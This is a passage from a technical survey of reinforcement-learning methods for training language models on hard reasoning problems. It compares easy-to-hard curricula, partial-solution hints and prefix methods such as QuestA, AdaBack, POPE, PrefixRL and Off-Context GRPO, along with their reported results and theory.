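| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

The model solved hard problems in one attempt less often as more easy problems were added to the mix. Pass@16 also fell, but by about the same amount with 256 easy problems as with 1,000. Going from 256 to 1,000 seems to have made the model less reliable on the hard problems without further reducing how many it could occasionally solve. The AIME score rose by 12 points compared with training on hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues point out that the easy set and the benchmarks overlap in difficulty.

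They attribute the losses to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns reward. In the simple model where a success rate p has slope p(1 − p), the slope is 0.21 for a problem solved 30% of the time and 0.005 for one solved 0.5% of the time, so the easy problem affects the shared parameters about 40 times as strongly. If the two problems push the parameters in different directions, the easy one determines the direction of the update, and progress on the hard one stalls.

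Dilution could explain part of the loss. With 1,000 easy problems in the mix, only one problem in five is hard, so each update includes far fewer attempts at hard problems. But dilution alone should only slow progress, whereas in the run with 256 easy problems, pass@32 on the hard set rose quickly at first and then levelled off below the score of the run with only hard problems.

To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained on just two problems, one easy and one hard. With the hard problem alone, the model got no reward until it happened to solve the problem, then learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made it learn the hard one much more slowly. The effect of adding a related easy problem, chosen for its similar wording, is unclear. According to the paper's text, it sped up learning slightly, but according to a figure caption, the model needed many more steps than with the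 hard problem alone. Both easy problems had about the same starting success rate, so difficulty can't explain the difference in their effects. But this is a single small experiment, and two problems with similar wording may need different methods.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, support the interference account. They first trained an image classifier mostly on a few common digits, then applied GRPO. GRPO training on the common digits lowered pass@k, while GRPO training on the rare ones raised it at first but later lowered it as the classifier forgot the common ones. They report a similar trade-off in language models, where mixed training mainly improves performance on easier problems, while long training on hard problems extends what the model can solve but makes it worse at easier ones. Qu and colleagues' table shows no such forgetting, since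 the AIME score rose slightly after training on hard problems alone.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is how much progress the model made without easy problems. On the hard graphs it made none, so adding easier ones could only help. In mathematics, training on hard problems alone raised success from 0.6% to 13.6%. Those problems were more solvable than 128 failures suggest, because in fresh attempts the starting model solved 7.4% of them at least once in 16 tries. Training on the mix with 256 easy problems also raised success, from 0.6% to 8.2%, but by less than training on hard problems alone, which did not work on the graphs.

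The studies also differ in that Prakash and Buvanesh tested on new graphs, while Qu and colleagues' hard set consisted of the training problems themselves. A model that sees the same 256 problems many times may learn things useful only for those problems. On new competition problems, both mixes had a higher pass@1 than training on hard problems alone. But pass@16 on HMMT was slightly higher with hard problems alone (63.8%) than with 256 easy ones added (62.8%) or 1,000 (60.1%). So we don't know how much of the advantage on the hard set would carry over to new hard problems.

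Easier problems probably also help more when they require the same skills as the hard ones. One search procedure solves every star graph, while competition problems call for many different ideas. But belonging to the same family of tasks isn't enough, as the two unhelpful kinds of graph show.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theory that fits much of this. They analyse a simplified transformer that already knows how to carry out single steps and has to learn to chain them. If Δ is roughly the margin by which the model prefers the right step, the learning signal from a problem with L steps is proportional to

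Δ^L · (1 − Δ).

For a long problem, the training signal is close to zero until Δ is high. Training on shorter problems raises Δ, but their signal fades as Δ approaches 1. If the next length is only a few times longer, it begins to produce a signal before the shorter one stops, so Δ keeps rising. If the gap is large, the model has to become nearly perfect on the short problems before the longer ones produce a signal, and training appears to stall for a long time.

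Multiplication experiments matched the prediction. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers within 100 updates, but when it trained only on five-digit numbers, it stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. When it trained on a mix of every length from three to nine digits, it learned to solve the lengths one after another. When the mix contained only three, six and nine digits, it never solved the nine-digit problems. These runs included a penalty for overlong answers, so the reward wasn't purely pass/fail.

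The graph results match this too. In the mix that worked, the easier graphs were half the size of the hard ones in both dimensions, while each mix that failed had a fivefold gap in one dimension. Qu and colleagues' mix also had a gap, between problems the model solved 30% of the time and problems it had failed 128 times. Problems with success rates of a few per cent might have bridged that gap, but Qu and colleagues didn't test this. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that adding harder problems almost always improved performance if the model still solved them occasionally, while persistently unsolved problems had erratic effects.

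Huang and colleagues vary only the length of a problem. As they acknowledge, a real problem may be hard because it requires a skill that can't be learned from easier ones, and training on problems of intermediate length wouldn't help.

### Whether the order matters

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) compared staged ordering with random mixing for the same number of updates. The models, with up to nine billion parameters, were trained on arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles and tested on harder problems than those in training. None of the staged schedules, including easy-to-hard, was consistently better than random mixing.

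The easier problems themselves helped a lot. After Llama-3.2-1B trained on word problems with one to five steps, its accuracy on problems with 11 or more steps rose from 3% to 27% with random mixing and to 28% with staged ordering. However, in the reported arithmetic results, the model could already solve some problems at every training level. At the hardest training level in one of these sets, its accuracy started at 4% and ended at 94% with either random mixing or staged ordering. With the hard graphs, by contrast, part of the training set would have yielded no correct answers at first.

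*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chains of easy, medium and hard versions of programming problems. The chains helped somewhat with medium and hard questions, but the overall differences were marginal.

### When a curriculum provably helps

In theory, training in stages helps more when the starting model almost never succeeds. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) treats a curriculum as a series of subtasks whose correct solutions become gradually rarer. The total training required grows in proportion to the number of stages, whereas training directly on the final task requires finding its rare correct solutions from the start. The proof assumes that suitable stages exist, but finding them is the difficult part in practice.

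Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, study adaptive selection. Let C be a measure of how poorly the starting model covers correct solutions, roughly the number of attempts it needs to find one. Let d be the complexity of the class of models and ε the error rate the developer will accept. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of rollouts needed is

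C · d / ε without a curriculum, and C · d + d / ε with one.

If C is 1,000 and ε is 1%, this is 100,000 · d compared with 1,100 · d. The saving comes from boosting, which concentrates each round of training on the problems the current model gets wrong, so this curriculum doesn't seek out easier problems. Poor coverage adds to the total only once, but if the starting model practically never finds a correct solution, C is enormous with or without the curriculum.

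*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), by the same researchers, reduces this difficulty by letting the learner cut a long problem into short blocks, train on them, and combine them into longer solutions. The starting model then needs a reasonable chance of success only on the short blocks. For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 100 steps in about one attempt in 38,000, but ten steps in 35% of attempts.

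The proof covers computations in which the current state, such as a running total, contains everything needed for the next step. Any stretch of such a computation is a complete problem with an answer the verifier can check. Mathematical proofs and competition problems rarely divide into parts that can be checked this way.

### Problems the model writes itself

If a dataset has no suitable easier problems, a model can try to write them. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one model writes a simpler, related problem for each unsolved Lean problem, and a second model, the solver, attempts both. The solver still earns a reward only for a valid proof, but the skills it learns from the simpler problem may not be ones the original requires.

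*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) adapts a model to a single target problem. A problem writer based on Qwen3-8B produces related problems and programs that compute their reference answers. The system then favours problems with a middling solve rate.

Answers to generated problems are less trustworthy without a formal verifier. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) describes an earlier system, R-Zero, which rewards a problem writer when about half of the solver's answers to a problem match the solver's most common answer. That answer serves as the label, and it becomes less reliable as the problems get harder. An ambiguous problem could also split the solver's answers, so the problem writer might be rewarded for one that isn't useful for practice.

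Rewriting an existing problem avoids the need for a new reference answer. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites open-ended problems that a model has failed 64 times in easier formats, which raises accuracy. Ordinary GRPO on the original versions brought little or no improvement. But a format that narrows the possible answers also makes lucky guesses more likely, so part of the higher success rate may not reflect better reasoning.

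*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) derives simpler subproblems from the solutions of hard problems. When such a subproblem was added to the prompt, the model solved 78 of 98 mathematics problems on which it had previously had no successes at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. Because the subproblems served as hints in this test, the gain doesn't establish that training on them would let the model solve the original problems unaided.

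## Revealing part of a solution

Developers can also train the model on the hard problem itself by adding a hint to the prompt, which is any information about a solution. The hint is often a prefix, the opening part of a reference solution, which the model has to complete. The outcome reward stays the same.

### A problem with five steps

Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model finds each one with a probability of 0.2 if the earlier ones are right. Its success rate p is then 0.2⁵ = 0.032%. If the developer reveals the first k steps, p rises to 0.2^(5 − k):

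| Steps revealed | Success rate p | Average rollouts until the first success | Groups of 8 with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032% | 3,125 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 125 | 6% |
| 4 | 20% | 5 | 83% |

Revealing two steps makes success 25 times as likely, but every attempt still fails in nearly all groups. With four steps revealed, most groups produce an update, though the model practises only the last step. Suppose practice raises its success on that step to 90%. With three steps revealed, the model then solves the problem 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, instead of 4%. If the developer keeps hiding one more step each time the model has mastered the previous one, p never falls below 13%. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for any number of steps, showing how a series of short searches can replace one that takes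 exponentially many attempts.

The argument assumes that the solution divides into steps, and that a step the model has practised with the earlier steps taken from the reference solution is just as easy when the model has written those earlier steps itself.

### From robots to language models

The idea comes from robotics. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa and colleagues started simulated robots close to their goal and moved the starting point further away as the robots improved. In 2018, Salimans and Chen took the starting points from an expert's demonstration, beginning near its end. The method suits language models well because a developer can start one anywhere in a solution by putting the earlier text in its context.

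Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to language models. They usually chose five or six starting points in each worked solution. Their first version moved from the last point to the first in stages, but it was only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy dropped whenever the stage changed. The final version, R3, trains on all the starting points at once. With Llama2-7B, it scored an average of 4.1 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning across eight reasoning tasks. On mathematics problems, a wrong answer still earned 0.1 or 0.2 if it was a number, so this wasn't a pure test of hints under an outcome reward.

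*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also tried moving the starting point backwards on GSM8K, but Amani and colleagues call the gains negligible. The paper speculates that the method would do better on harder problems with more steps.

### One length for every problem

The simplest rule reveals the same share of every solution. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, lower this share once during training:

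1. They start with 26,000 problems that a weak model solved at most once in eight attempts.
2. They add the first half of the reference solution to each prompt and keep the problems that the model in training then solves at most four times in eight.
3. They train for 100 steps.
4. They cut the hints to the first quarter of the solution, select problems again and train for another 1,900 steps.

With Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model from NVIDIA, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. Most of the gain came from the training itself, since the same training without hints reached 60.4%. The hints saved time, as the model reached 61.1% after only 1,100 steps. But when Li and colleagues left half of each solution in the prompt for all 2,000 steps, accuracy was 60.3%, no better than without hints. Adding a final stage with no hints did not improve accuracy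 either.

Their counts for the model before training show why a single length is awkward:

| Share of the solution revealed | Never solved in 8 attempts | Solved 1–7 times | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 61% | 25% |
| 25% | 12% | 60% | 27% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 31% | 68% |

Revealing a quarter of the solution makes little difference. Revealing half lets the model solve nearly all the problems it had failed, but two thirds of the problems then become so easy that every attempt succeeds. QuestA discards the problems that have become too easy, which by these counts leaves only about 1,850 of the 26,000 when half the solution is revealed. It is unclear how the hints produced the last three points of accuracy, since the model spent 95% of its training on hints that revealed a quarter of the solution, and these had barely changed its success rate at the start.

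The best share to reveal also varies between experiments. In *ADHint* (2025), results were best when hints were capped at 20% of the solution, and worse with higher or lower caps.

Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smoother schedule. Each hint is part of a sketch of the reasoning. Its initial length depends on how often the model solved the problem before reinforcement learning began, and it shrinks as training proceeds. Baidu claims that this speeds up training on the hardest problems, but it is reporting on its own model. Such a schedule also shortens the hint whether or not the model has learned to do without it.

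### Letting results set the length

AdaBack, the method of Amani and colleagues, searches separately for how much of each problem's solution to reveal. It keeps a range of possible shares, initially 0 to 100%, and picks one at random. If the group's average reward is below a threshold, such as 0.5, that share becomes the new minimum. Otherwise it becomes the new maximum, and the minimum returns to zero. For example, if the model does well with 60% of a solution, AdaBack next picks a share between 0 and 60%. If the model then does badly with 20%, the next share is between 20% and 60%. Occasionally AdaBack reveals nothing, so that the model also practises without help.

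Amani and colleagues tested this on an artificial puzzle with 16 steps and a 50% chance of guessing each one, so a random attempt succeeds once in 65,536. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way learned the puzzle in under 700 iterations. Ordinary reinforcement learning never got beyond the 0.1 reward for correct formatting, and R3 still hadn't reached the full reward after 16,000 iterations.

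The gains on mathematics were smaller. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, a model of the same size reached 43.2% on GSM8K with AdaBack and 36.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison is fair because both runs had access to the solutions. A model with three billion parameters scored slightly lower with AdaBack (70.7%) than with ordinary reinforcement learning (72.7%). AdaBack also did not help models that quickly learned to solve nearly all of the training problems anyway.

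AdaBack learns about a problem only when the problem comes up in training, so it works poorly with large collections. In Beliaev's experiments, the model saw each problem only two or three times, which is too few for a separate search. AdaPrefix-GRPO, the method in that paper, therefore adjusts one base length for the whole collection:

1. Before training, it finds the length at which the model solves about half of a sample of problems. It also estimates the difficulty of every problem from four attempts.
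2. Each problem gets the base length, plus or minus up to 15 percentage points depending on its difficulty.
3. Every ten updates, the method compares the recent share of correct rollouts with 50% and adjusts the base length.
4. During the last fifth of training, a falling limit brings all the hints down to zero.

For the third step, the method draws a straight line through its last two measurements. Suppose 64% of rollouts were correct with 60% of the solution revealed, and 60% were correct with 55% revealed. The line reaches 50% correct with 42.5% revealed. The method changes the share revealed by at most five points at a time, so the next hints reveal 50% of the solution. The target is 50% correct because the factor σ in Bay and Yearick's identity is largest when half the rollouts in a group are correct.

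Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard problems and tested it without hints on 1,000 others from the same collection:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No hints (GRPO) | 30.1% |
| Several fixed lengths per problem, chosen before training (PrefixRL) | 36.2% |
| One length for all, lowered on a schedule | 36.8% |
| One length for all, adjusted to the results | 45.3% |
| The same, with an offset for difficulty | 48.2% |

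All the runs used the same amount of compute, not counting AdaPrefix-GRPO's measurements before training. Adjusting the length of the revealed part to the results seems to matter much more than the exact target. Targets from 37.5% to 62.5% correct gave accuracies between 46.5% and 48.2%, a difference well within the margin of error, while a target of 12.5% gave 41.9%. AdaPrefix-GRPO's advantage over GRPO fell from 22 points for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 9 points for the one with 4 billion.

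These results need independent confirmation. Beliaev worked alone and has not released the training code. The GRPO run was also short, with about 112 updates and a single pass through the data, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain after longer training.

### Choosing which steps to reveal

A prefix always reveals the early steps, but the model may be stuck on a later one. Suppose a solution has five steps, and the model finds the fourth 1% of the time and each of the others 90% of the time, so its success rate is 0.66%. Revealing the first two steps raises this to 0.81%, while revealing only the fourth raises it to 66%.

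In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to find such steps in advance. GPT-4 rates each step of a reference solution from 1 to 5, mainly by how much the later steps depend on it. Their method, PieceHint, gives the model up to three of the highest-rated steps as a hint, with more help on harder problems. Each time the model has trained on a problem twice more, PieceHint removes the lowest-rated step that remains in the hint.

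They trained Nemotron-1.5B with several kinds of hint and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Hints during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 55.5% |
| First half of the solution | 56.5% |
| Random steps | 58.7% |
| First quarter of the solution | 60.4% |
| Highest-rated steps, never removed | 60.8% |
| Highest-rated steps, gradually removed | 62.6% |

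The order is plausible, but some of the gaps are small. In a second comparison, which was supposed to use the same conditions, revealing the first quarter of the solution gave 58.8% instead of 60.4%.

The content of the hints also matters less than the table suggests. On AIME 2024, the model scored 44.0% before training and 54.5% after training with PieceHint. When Fang and colleagues used contradictory hints, it still reached 50.6%, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on good hints. They don't report a run of this model without hints, but a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.8% when trained using GRPO without hints and 62.9% with PieceHint.

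One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about counting the heads of farm animals. The model solved it 0% of the time without help, 6% with the first three steps, and 44% with the three steps that PieceHint chose. But one of the chosen steps derives the number 14, which is also the final answer. Important steps often come late in a solution, so revealing them can leave the model with little to do.

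PieceHint isn't designed for problems the model never solves. Fang and colleagues trained only on problems that the model already solved in 10–40% of its attempts, and results were worse when they used only hard problems, including some it couldn't solve. Their figures also can't be compared directly with QuestA's. The same untrained Nemotron model scores 44% on AIME 2024 in one paper and 62% in the other, probably because the test settings differed.

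*Unlocking the Unsolvable* notes that results depend mostly on the schedule, and that no best practice has emerged for when to shorten the hints.

### How many rollouts a hint can save

Li and colleagues support QuestA with two theorems. The first assumes that the model trains without hints, that its success rate on every training problem is below some small number δ, and that the algorithm updates the model only when a rollout succeeds. After 1/δ rollouts, there is still at least about a 37% chance that none has succeeded and the model hasn't changed.

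Giving the model part of a solution as a hint can reduce the number of attempts it needs. Suppose the model has probability δ′ of writing the hint itself, and the same probability of then completing the solution correctly. Without the hint, it has to do both, which takes about 1/δ′² attempts. If the developer supplies the hint, it needs only about 1/δ′. A hint that divides the difficulty evenly therefore reduces the number of attempts to about its square root. With δ′ = 1%, the number falls from 10,000 to 100.

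The paper's formal definition sets δ′ slightly above √δ, which seems to be a mistake. The unaided success rate would then be greater than δ, which contradicts the first theorem's assumption. The argument works if δ′ is slightly below √δ, as in the paper's two-step example.

The second theorem states that some algorithm can reach a 99% success rate on the training problems without hints, using a number of rollouts per problem proportional to 1/δ′. The proof replaces the language model with a table that has a separate adjustable number for every problem-solution pair. A hint restricts the search to some of the solutions. Once the search finds a correct one, a single very large update makes that solution almost certain, even without the hint.

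A language model that trains with a hint in its prompt learns what to write after the hint. The main difficulty is getting it to manage without one, which the proof doesn't address. In the table, the algorithm can apply what it found with the hint directly to the original problem. The table also rules out any transfer between problems, so the theorem doesn't cover new ones. The first theorem is similarly limited, because it requires every training problem to be out of reach, while an ordinary collection also contains easier ones.

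The square root is also a favourable case. If all the difficulty is in one step, a prefix that stops before that step barely helps, and one that includes it leaves the model almost nothing to learn.

### Abstract hints

A prefix commits the model to one route and makes it continue from text someone else wrote. An abstract hint names a useful fact or outlines a plan, and the model writes the whole solution itself. In the original five-step example, a hint that doubles the chance of finding each step raises the success rate from 0.032% to about 1%. This is slightly higher than the rate from revealing the first two steps, and the model still practises all five steps.

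*Scaf-GRPO* (2025) combines both kinds of help. DeepSeek-R1 turns each reference solution into hints at three levels: the knowledge the problem requires, a plan, and the solution divided into steps. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) introduces NuRL, in which the model writes its own hints. The hints worked best when they were abstract and when the model received them only on problems it couldn't solve unaided. NuRL beat strong baselines using the model's own hints, and hints from a stronger model improved it further. It also increased the share of problems the model could solve at all, rather than only making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

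Abstract hints are harder to adjust than prefixes. A program can cut a prefix to any length, but making an abstract hint more or less helpful requires rewriting it, and a carelessly written hint may give away the answer. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints that address a particular failed attempt, and penalises hints that reveal the answer.

### Where the solutions come from

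Most of these methods need a reference solution for every problem. For QuestA and AdaPrefix-GRPO, the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than the models being trained. QuestA uses only R1's final write-up, not the long exploratory reasoning before it. The write-up contains conclusions without the false starts, so even a short piece can reveal a lot.

A developer can also cut prefixes from correct rollouts, as PrefixRL does, and these may be easier for the model to continue. In Beliaev's test, this gave 46.2% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for reference solutions, a difference within the margin of error. But if the model never solves a problem, there are no correct rollouts to cut from, so the prefix has to come from a person or a stronger model. A developer training the strongest model available may have only human solutions.

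Revealing more of a correct solution doesn't always help the model. When Beliaev compared neighbouring prefix lengths, the longer prefix lowered the success rate in about 6% of cases, most of which involved long prefixes written in a style unlike the model's own.

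## Whether skills learned with hints survive without them

A model trained with hints gets a problem and part of a solution during training, but only the problem afterwards. Although the verifier applies the same test in both cases, the best way to pass it may differ.

*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how training with hints can favor an approach that fails without them. In its example, a model can choose between a shortcut that exploits the hint and sound reasoning. The shortcut always works with the hint and never without it, while sound reasoning works, say, 30% of the time with or without it. If every training prompt contains a hint, the shortcut earns more reward. It still earns more if only half the prompts contain one, because it succeeds 50% of the time on average, compared with 30% for sound reasoning.

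This example assumes that the model has to treat both prompts alike. A language model can detect whether its prompt contains a hint, so it could copy the hint when there is one and reason when there isn't. Training with hints would then neither help nor hurt. Hints are useful only if learning to respond well with them also improves the model's responses without them.

### A short prefix on half the prompts

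POPE, the method of Qu and colleagues, uses human-written solutions as follows:

1. For each hard problem, the starting model tries prefixes of several evenly spaced lengths. POPE keeps the shortest one that leads to at least one success.
2. If no prefix works, POPE picks a random one that covers less than a quarter of the solution.
3. An instruction tells the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
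4. The model trains with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided prompts. The prefix for each problem never changes, and the model doesn't train on the prefix's own tokens.

Qu and colleagues added this guidance to three training mixes and tested the results without hints. Each cell gives the score without guidance, then the score with it:

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
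|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% → 15.5% | 32.9% → 42.5% | 49.6% → 53.1% | 31.0% → 37.8% | 63.8% → 67.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% → 14.3% | 23.8% → 38.9% | 57.2% → 58.8% | 37.2% → 38.1% | 62.8% → 67.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% → 14.0% | 25.1% → 36.4% | 61.9% → 62.0% | 37.0% → 40.5% | 60.1% → 70.4% |

When the model trained only on hard problems, guidance raised pass@16 on the hard set by nearly ten points, or about 25 problems, but raised pass@1 by only two points. Guidance mainly helped the model occasionally solve more problems. It also prevented most of the damage from adding easy problems to the training mix.

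The competition scores rose in every comparison, which is better evidence of a general skill than gains on the training problems. But the gains on AIME were small, and the table gives only one score per setting.

The starting model failed each hard problem 128 times but then solved 7.4% of them within 16 new tries. Qu and colleagues don't explain this, but chance is enough to account for it. The model's average success rate on the set was 0.57%. A problem with that success rate has a 48% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts and an 8.7% chance of being solved within 16, which is close to the reported 7.4%. Much of the hard set therefore probably consisted of rarely solved problems, so the results don't show that a hint can teach a model to solve a problem it has no chance of solving without one.

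### The backtracking explanation

A model given the start of a solution as a hint can learn to finish it, but it isn't clear how this helps with the whole problem, since the model would almost never write that start itself. Other methods gradually shorten the hint, whereas POPE keeps it fixed.

Qu and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning models check earlier steps, restate the problem and sometimes start again, instead of simply continuing from where the hint stops. A successful guided rollout can therefore contain the model's own attempts at the early part of the solution, and the update makes these more likely too. Without the hint, the model then only has to reach a point similar to one it has already learned to continue from, rather than reproduce the hint itself.

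If backtracking connects guided and unguided rollouts, then instructing the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in the hint should weaken that connection. With this instruction, the model solved more problems with hints than it did under the original instruction, but its pass@32 without hints was lower.

In one example, the problem asked for the largest possible value of a sum. The hint defined the sum and began to construct numbers that would make it large. After training with the original instruction, the model, without the hint, also looked for extreme cases, although it didn't use the hint's construction. After training with the modified instruction, it tried making all the numbers equal and then turned to standard inequalities.

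The experiment is good evidence that success with a hint is a poor measure of what the model has learned. It is weaker evidence for backtracking in particular, because the new instruction also made the model write fragments instead of complete solutions. Fragments are less like what the model has to write without a hint, and this difference alone could have reduced transfer.

### Changes that spread through shared parameters

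Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, attribute transfer to the model's shared parameters. Their method, PrefixRL, takes prefixes from the model's own correct rollouts, so it doesn't need human solutions. They chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed 512 times and kept sampling until they had one correct rollout for each. They cut each rollout at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length to make 3,000 prefixed problems, and trained on these together with the 1,000 originals.

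A separate experiment left out the original, unguided problems. Performance improved first at the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually with no prefix at all. This took much longer when training used only very long prefixes, but the gain was measurable after 800 updates. Transfer therefore doesn't require unguided problems in the training mix.

The researchers also tracked which methods the model mentioned while it trained on prefixes of a single problem. At first, about 90% of its guided responses mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in more than half of the prefixes. This share fell during training, while the share mentioning a theorem of Dirichlet's rose from under 2%. The same shift occurred in the early part of the responses it wrote without a prefix. The model was evidently not just learning to reproduce the hint.

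In another test, the prompt included a different problem and its full solution. The model initially had almost no success on either of two related problems. When it trained on the first with the second and its solution in the prompt, its pass@4 reached 63% on the first and 60% on the second, although it never trained to answer the second. Training on the first alone raised its pass@4 to only 18%. Including an unrelated problem in the prompt didn't help.

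Setlur and colleagues conclude that the model does more than attach a learned ending to a beginning it finds by itself. Their account still overlaps with the one Qu and colleagues give in the POPE paper, which Setlur also worked on. Both rely on shared parameters to carry learning between similar points in a solution, and Setlur and colleagues suggest that backtracking may explain the result with related problems. The tests on single problems show that guided and unguided responses change together, but they can't separate these causes.

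### What PrefixRL proves and what it costs

Setlur and colleagues prove that any policy that is best on the combined set of prefixed and original problems is also best on the originals. The proof assumes that the model could learn to write each collected correct rollout with certainty. Such a model would score 100% on every prompt, so any policy that is best on the combined set must also score 100% on the originals. The shortcut example doesn't contradict this, because no policy there always succeeds on both prompts. But real training usually stops well short of 100%, and the theorem doesn't rule out a conflict between the prefixed and original problems before that point.

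In a constructed worst case, the number of rollouts ordinary training needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution. With prefixes, it grows only polynomially, because the model can learn the last step first and work backwards. But this count excludes the sampling needed to find the correct rollouts that the prefixes come from. If correct rollouts are exponentially rare, finding one by sampling the model takes exponentially many attempts.

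Even counting the compute used for the search, PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy as the strongest alternative with about half the compute. That alternative fine-tuned the model on the correct rollouts before reinforcement learning. PrefixRL's final accuracy on the original problems was 45 points higher for the Llama model and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B. On AIME 2025, the Llama model's pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

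PrefixRL also scored more than ten points higher than LUFFY on new competition problems. LUFFY replaces one of the model's own rollouts in a group with an expert solution. Prefixes written by the Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own prefixes.

### Applying the update to the original prompt

POPE and PrefixRL sample a rollout with a hint, then change how likely the model is to write that rollout when given the hint. Off-Context GRPO, by Agrawal and colleagues, instead changes how likely the model is to write the same rollout without the hint. When they did this with no further correction, the updates grew very large and the reward collapsed.

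The correction is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies each guided rollout's contribution by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. Suppose that a hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50%, and that there are three kinds of rollout:

| Kind of rollout | Probability with the hint | Probability without it | Weight |
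|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, relies on the hint | 49.9% | 0.01% | 0.0002 |
| Correct, uses the model's usual route | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.9 |
| Incorrect | 50% | 99.9% | 2.0 |

The weighted reward averages 0.1%, which correctly matches the success rate without the hint. But 90% of this average comes from rollouts that occur once in a thousand guided attempts, so a group of 16 contains one only 1.6% of the time. The hint makes success 500 times as likely but hardly reduces the noise: the standard deviation of a single rollout's weighted reward is 28 times its average, compared with 32 times without the hint.

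If a different hint made both kinds of correct rollout 500 times as likely, every success would have a weight of 0.002, and the standard deviation would only equal the average. Estimating the success rate equally well would then take about 1/800 as many rollouts as with the first hint. Importance weights therefore work well when correct rollouts with the hint resemble the ones the model would write without it.

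Even then, the average update is no larger than in ordinary training. With exact weights and no division by the standard deviation, it equals ∇p in both cases, which vanishes as p approaches zero. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that failures can still provide an update when p is near zero. But the average of ∇log π over all unguided rollouts is zero, so if nearly all of them fail, the average over the failures must also be close to zero.

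Unlike this theory, the program weights each token separately and clips the weights. If each of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 0.99, the whole rollout has a weight of 0.00004, but with separate weights each token keeps 99% of its credit. This makes training more stable and may be why the method can learn from guided successes at all, but the updates no longer exactly optimize the unguided success rate.

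Agrawal and colleagues also bound the variance of a single token's weight by e^(2nη) − 1, where n is the number of tokens in the hint and η is the most that any one hint token can change the log-probability of the next token. For a hint of 100 tokens, the bound is 6.4 if η is 0.01 and about 22,000 if η is 0.05. This is a reason to keep hints short, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the noise will be small.

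They trained three Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems that each had failed 64 times, using their own versions of POPE and PrefixRL for comparison. The table gives pass@1 without hints, on the training problems and averaged over three sets of new problems:

| Method | 7B, training | 7B, new | 3B, training | 3B, new | 1.5B, training | 1.5B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0% | 27.8% | 1.0% | 23.5% | 1.8% | 17.6% |
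| PrefixRL | 4.0% | 28.4% | 4.5% | 23.4% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| POPE | 6.8% | 30.3% | 6.1% | 24.0% | 2.9% | 17.9% |
| Off-Context GRPO | 6.2% | 31.7% | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.5% | 19.4% |

Off-Context GRPO did best on new problems at every model size, but POPE did best on the hard training problems. With the 3B model, Off-Context GRPO hardly improved on the hard problems, which is expected if its updates shrink as the success rate falls. Agrawal and colleagues say that methods without the correction do worse than GRPO in smaller models, but their table shows this for PrefixRL and not for POPE.

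The results for the two smaller models come from single runs. The comparison may also disadvantage POPE, because Qwen2.5 models aren't reasoning models and probably backtrack less. Agrawal and colleagues' own guided prompt includes an instruction not to repeat or paraphrase the partial solution, similar to the one that reduced transfer in Qu and colleagues' experiment. If Agrawal and colleagues also used this prompt for POPE, their version would have been weaker than the original.

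### Training a model to write hints that transfer

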